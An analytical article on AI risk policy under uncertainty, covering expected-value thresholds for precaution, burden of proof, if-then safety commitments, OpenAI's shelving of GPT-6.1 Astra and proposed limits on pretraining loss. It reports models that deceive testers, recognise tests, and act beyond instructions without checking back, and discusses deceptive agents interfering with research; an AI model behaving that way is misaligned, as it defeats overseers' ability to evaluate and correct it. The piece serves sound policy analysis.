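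Google DeepMind accepts this reasoning for severe harms, and Lifland and colleagues draw a much more drastic conclusion from it. They believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Ideally, they would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz thinks self-improvement at the speed METR's findings suggest would probably kill everyone.

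Narayanan and Kapoor reply that small errors come before large ones. In their example, a robot's owner tells it to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owner will switch it off and the developer will redesign it. Organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable on less important ones, so systems that take instructions dangerously literally should fail early, while the damage is still small.

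This reply is weakest for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. But some models already recognise tests, so good behaviour in an early trial is weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. They also leave military AI out of their analysis and acknowledge that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data.

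#### Whether estimates of extinction risk can guide policy

People who fear irreversible harm often multiply its probability by its severity, so that even a small chance of extinction outweighs most other concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probabilities. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their argument that insurers can set prices because they have records of past losses, but estimates of AI risk have no comparable basis.

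Narayanan and Kapoor separate two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. An estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade, by contrast, mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee, so more observation won't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if, as with the asteroid, the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this group, and would therefore make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy.

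There is good evidence that expert estimates about AI depend heavily on how the question is asked. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers, who estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A random subset answered a similar question about automating all occupations, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. This subset had first estimated dates for several specific jobs, which may have pushed their final answers later. A policy based on such estimates could change completely with the wording of a questionnaire.

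But unreliable estimates don't make a risk low, and a lack of past cases can't by itself justify ignoring a danger. Astronomers had no record of past collisions by the asteroid YR4 and relied on well-tested physics instead. No one has actuarial data on nuclear war either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat it as a speculative risk. AI risk has no tested theory behind it, which justifies a wide range of estimates, including some high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that a figure such as 10% shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but governments still have to decide what to do about a risk whose size they don't know.

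#### Precautions can do lasting harm too

Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and could deprive defenders of tools they need. Releasing models openly spreads those tools but could let out something that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that policymakers can simply compromise between the two views. They favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with surprises by protecting democratic institutions, building technical and policy skills, and choosing measures that help however AI develops.

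The argument for resilience is a strong reply to the idea that precaution is automatically the safe choice, but it helps less against a harm that society could not recover from, since resilience depends on surviving the initial harm. On AI that improves itself, the two sides have moved closer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still puts resilience at the centre of policy, but also calls for evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement. Narayanan thinks people will stay in control as long as AI development depends on them at enough points, and that this could break down if AI systems built their successors without human involvement. He suggests that regulators focus on this closed loop, which he considers a more important and more practical target than computing power or superintelligence. Nobody has yet observed such a loop, so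 in this case he is willing to consider a rule before the harm has occurred.

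## Deciding what to do before the evidence is complete

OpenAI restricted its Astra model on 7 August 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence that the model had critical hacking abilities. On 1 September, more than three weeks later and after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the company's threshold for such abilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

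There is nothing inconsistent in that. How much evidence people need before they act depends on what each kind of mistake would cost, so it can be much less than they need before they believe. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *e* of a harm of size *L*, and the harm has a probability *p*. The precaution prevents an average loss of *peL*, so it is worth taking when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

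If *C* is 10, *L* is 1,000 and *e* is 0.5, the threshold is 10/500, or 2%. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 5% thinks it very unlikely, but should still pay for the precaution, because spending 10 prevents an average loss of 25. At 1%, the precaution would prevent an average loss of only 5, so they should not pay for it.

The threshold also helps to decide which tests are worth running. Suppose again that a test catches 70% of dangerous models and gives false alarms for 5% of harmless ones, and assume for simplicity that every dangerous model causes the harm. If a person starts with a probability of 10%, a pass lowers it to 3.4%. That is still above the 2% threshold, so the test is useless to them because they will take the precaution whatever the result. The test would have to catch about 83% of dangerous models before a pass could change their decision. The original test is useful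 to a person who starts at 1%, because an alarm raises the probability to 12% and makes the precaution worthwhile.

### The value of waiting

The 2% threshold applies to a choice between acting now and never acting. People can often wait and act later if evidence of danger turns up. Whether they should wait depends on what they would learn, how likely they are to learn it in time, and what they could no longer undo by then.

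Suppose there is a chance *q* that waiting will reveal whether the danger is real before it can do any harm. If it is real, people can still pay *C* for the precaution, and if it isn't, they pay nothing. If the answer comes too late, a real danger costs them the *eL* that the precaution would have saved. Acting now costs *C*, while waiting costs *p*[*qC* + (1 − *q*)*eL*] on average. Acting now is therefore better when

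*p* > *C*/[*qC* + (1 − *q*)*eL*].

| Chance of learning in time | Act now if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the danger has a 5% probability, waiting is better when the chance of a timely answer, *q*, is 90%, and acting is better when it is 50%. Two people can thus agree about how likely and how severe a danger is and still disagree about what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to give plenty of warning, which implies a high *q*, while Yudkowsky expects no clear alarm, which implies a low one.

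The calculation assumes that the precaution works just as well later. If safeguards take two years to build, a warning one year ahead comes too late. It also assumes that people can't reverse the precaution. If the cost of 10 is spread evenly over ten years, and a year of research shows that the danger isn't real, people who acted at once and then stopped have lost only 1. A company can reverse a delay by releasing the model next month, but nobody can recall the copies of a model published for anyone to download.

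*q* is also not fixed. People learn little by waiting unless somebody is running tests and recording incidents, so a government that postpones a rule without paying for research may know no more when the postponement ends.

### Harms as large as one likes

If *L* in the example rises from 1,000 to a trillion, the threshold falls from 2% to two in a hundred billion. Almost any precaution then passes, and anyone can defend a favourite policy by imagining a large enough disaster. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. Nick Bostrom later wrote a version in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth giving it up.

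The same reasoning can support opposite policies. It can be used to argue that AI development must stop because AI might end humanity, or that it must never stop because only advanced AI could save humanity from some future plague. If *L* is unlimited, the choice between these policies depends on tiny differences between two made-up probabilities.

Capping *L*, for example by counting only people alive today, may not help much. If the risk is that all 8 billion die, and a precaution halves that risk but does harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths, the threshold for taking it is a risk of one in four million. A lower cap would solve the problem, but only by treating some deaths as if they did not matter.

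Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, as people do when they cross a road. But the result depends on how one divides up the risk. A danger with a one-in-a-million chance of striking each day has about a 1% chance of striking within 10,000 days, or 27 years, so someone who ignored it each day would end up ignoring a 1% risk.

One can also argue that extravagant claims are less believable. If the mugger promises ten times as much but is twenty times less likely to be telling the truth, the offer is half as good. This argument works well against muggers, who can change the number at will. But probabilities won't necessarily fall fast enough in other cases, and a large danger can still be plausible. Astronomers, for example, don't consider a predicted asteroid impact less likely just because it would be severe.

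None of these answers is fully satisfactory, but the case for precautions against AI doesn't have to rest on tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10% should take the precaution in the example if *L* exceeds 200. The question is then whether 10% is a reasonable figure, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. One way to test a precaution is to set *L* to a loss that sceptics also consider possible, such as a very destructive cyberattack. If the precaution is still worth taking, nobody has to settle the value of humanity's future first. The argument for it is weak if it is worth taking only when *L* is astronomical.

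### What precaution costs

*C* includes any losses from delaying AI development, as well as the salaries of people who do the paperwork. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because people would lose benefits in medicine and elsewhere. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in continuing, but he also argues for slowing down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position.

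A precaution can also create a danger of its own. If it has a probability *r* of causing another harm of size *M*, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *rM*)/(*eL*).

In the example, a 1% chance that the precaution causes a harm of 1,000 adds 10 to its cost and doubles the threshold to 4%. Researchers call one such danger an overhang. If companies are barred from training stronger models but keep inventing better methods, unused progress builds up. Somebody could steal it, or a company that broke the rule could use it to catch up very quickly. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from the later burst of progress exceeds the value of the extra time.

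People who want stricter measures also consider the risk of falling behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last, so he considers an agreement necessary.

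### Who has to supply the evidence

An American drugmaker can't sell a new medicine until it has given the regulator evidence that the medicine is safe and, since 1962, that it works. For many other products, the regulator has to show a danger before it can stop sales. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. A court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency hadn't justified it well enough, although doctors had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer.

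When developers have the burden of proof, delays hurt people who would have benefited from the product. Medicines are also easier to test than general-purpose AI, because a drug trial examines one substance for one disease, while a model has countless uses and no test can prove that it lacks a dangerous ability. A workable rule for AI would therefore require developers to show only that the remaining risk is below a stated level.

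When regulators have the burden of proof, an AI company can avoid a restriction by withholding evidence, because companies hold most of it. It makes sense to divide the burden, so that developers have to produce the evidence and regulators have to show that it justifies a restriction. The division could also depend on the stakes. A shop's chatbot might go on sale unless somebody showed that it was dangerous, while a model with signs of a weapons-related ability would wait until its developer showed that the safeguards worked.

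Injured people can also sue a company that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from such claims, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. A lawsuit requires a survivor, an identifiable culprit and a company that can pay, and a catastrophe could leave none of these.

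### Policies that produce evidence

People who disagree about the burden of proof can still agree to collect more evidence. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (*Science*, July 2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues treat the shortage of evidence as something policy can change. They also concede that calls for evidence can serve as an excuse, since tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty to delay action.

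| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Incentives for developers to test their models and work with outsiders, who would disclose who paid them and whether they could publish bad news |
| Disclosure | Major companies tell the public, and not only governments, about their safety practices |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of harmful incidents, with clear rules on who must report what to whom |
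| Protection for researchers | A legal shield for people who attack a model's safeguards in good faith and report what they find |
| Defences outside AI | Better computer security, and measures aimed at sellers of biological materials |
| Scientific consensus | International expert reports like those on climate change |

Most of these measures raise *q*, the chance of learning about a danger in time, and they overlap heavily with the 15 goals Casper and colleagues proposed. Protecting researchers takes especially few resources. Many companies' terms of service forbid the attacks safety testers need to perform, and 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection in May 2024. Better defences would be worth having even if AI added nothing to the danger, because criminals already break into computers without it.

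Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. This sensibly avoids blaming AI for information that anyone could already look up. It is less helpful for loss of control, because search engines don't pose that risk and there is nothing to compare it with.

The article recommends rules that link evidence to responses in advance, which governments already use in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People who expect a danger next year can agree to such a rule with people who think the danger will never come, because the sceptics expect the rule never to take effect. The article doesn't specify how much evidence would justify restricting a model.

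### Commitments that take effect at a measured ability

AI companies have made promises of this form, known as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated ability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before going further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people who have basic technical training create and use biological weapons.

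Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. It defined levels of AI ability and the protection each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide that protection in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with admitting the change openly, but objected that it would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders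 should hold the company to.

Anthropic's reason makes some sense under the action threshold. If rivals will soon release an equally dangerous model, a pause by one company prevents less of the harm. When *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 20%, and the lost business may raise *C* as well. This is an argument for binding every company at once. It also means a voluntary promise is least dependable when competition is fiercest, which is when people most need it.

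In September, the finding about Astra's hacking abilities triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards under OpenAI's framework. But such a trigger works only if somebody can measure the ability, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. A commitment should therefore specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. It could require extra safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, a precaution that several developers took voluntarily in 2025. It should also set the trigger well below the dangerous level, so the developer has time to prepare.

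### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reports that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. These problems matter most when a model works without human help, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in that kind of work.

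Evidence of bad tendencies was enough, without proof that the model would cause a disaster, because the precaution required a fairly small sacrifice. Customers waited about a month longer for an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. OpenAI still lost sales and publicity, so the decision is better evidence of a working safety process than a written policy would be.

It is one decision, though, and OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Cancelling the release also didn't by itself restrict use inside the company, where a deceptive agent could interfere with research. Jain acknowledged this, saying OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. GPT-6.2 Astra's release is less informative than its predecessor's failure, because deceiving testers reveals a problem, but a model that passes may have either improved or recognised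 the test.

### Limits based on training loss

In November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a trigger that doesn't require guessing which dangerous ability will come next. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. If a model gives a probability of *p*ᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss is the average of −ln *p*ᵢ over all the pieces. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

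Companies would agree on a level of loss, together with other measurements, and promise not to go below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Loss would have taken eleven months to cross the window at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves very little time for anyone who plans to wait for evidence about models in that window.

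People who often disagree supported the idea. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes approving comments on OpenAI's data from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, from Ajeya Cotra of METR and from Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027. Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned of drawbacks in using it as a limit.

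A limit on loss would not account for capability gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Such a limit would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set just below GPT-4's level might have missed most of the progress in between.

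Comparing loss between companies is also awkward. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, each with a total surprise of 140 units. A model that divides the passage into 200 pieces has a loss of 0.70 per piece, while one that divides it into 250 has a loss of 0.56. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily prepare such a set, but they think auditors would also have to look for cheating. For example, a company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its measured loss infinite. They would still welcome the limit as proposed if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and would like it much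 more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

Companies could publish other figures alongside loss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first is directly relevant to the self-improvement that Kaplan most wants to keep under human oversight, and reinforcement learning can't hide it.

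Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would give evaluators time for a study that might find something the company had missed, rather than just a quick check. METR had two weeks (ten business days) for its limited tests of Claude Opus 5.5, but its assessment of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks.
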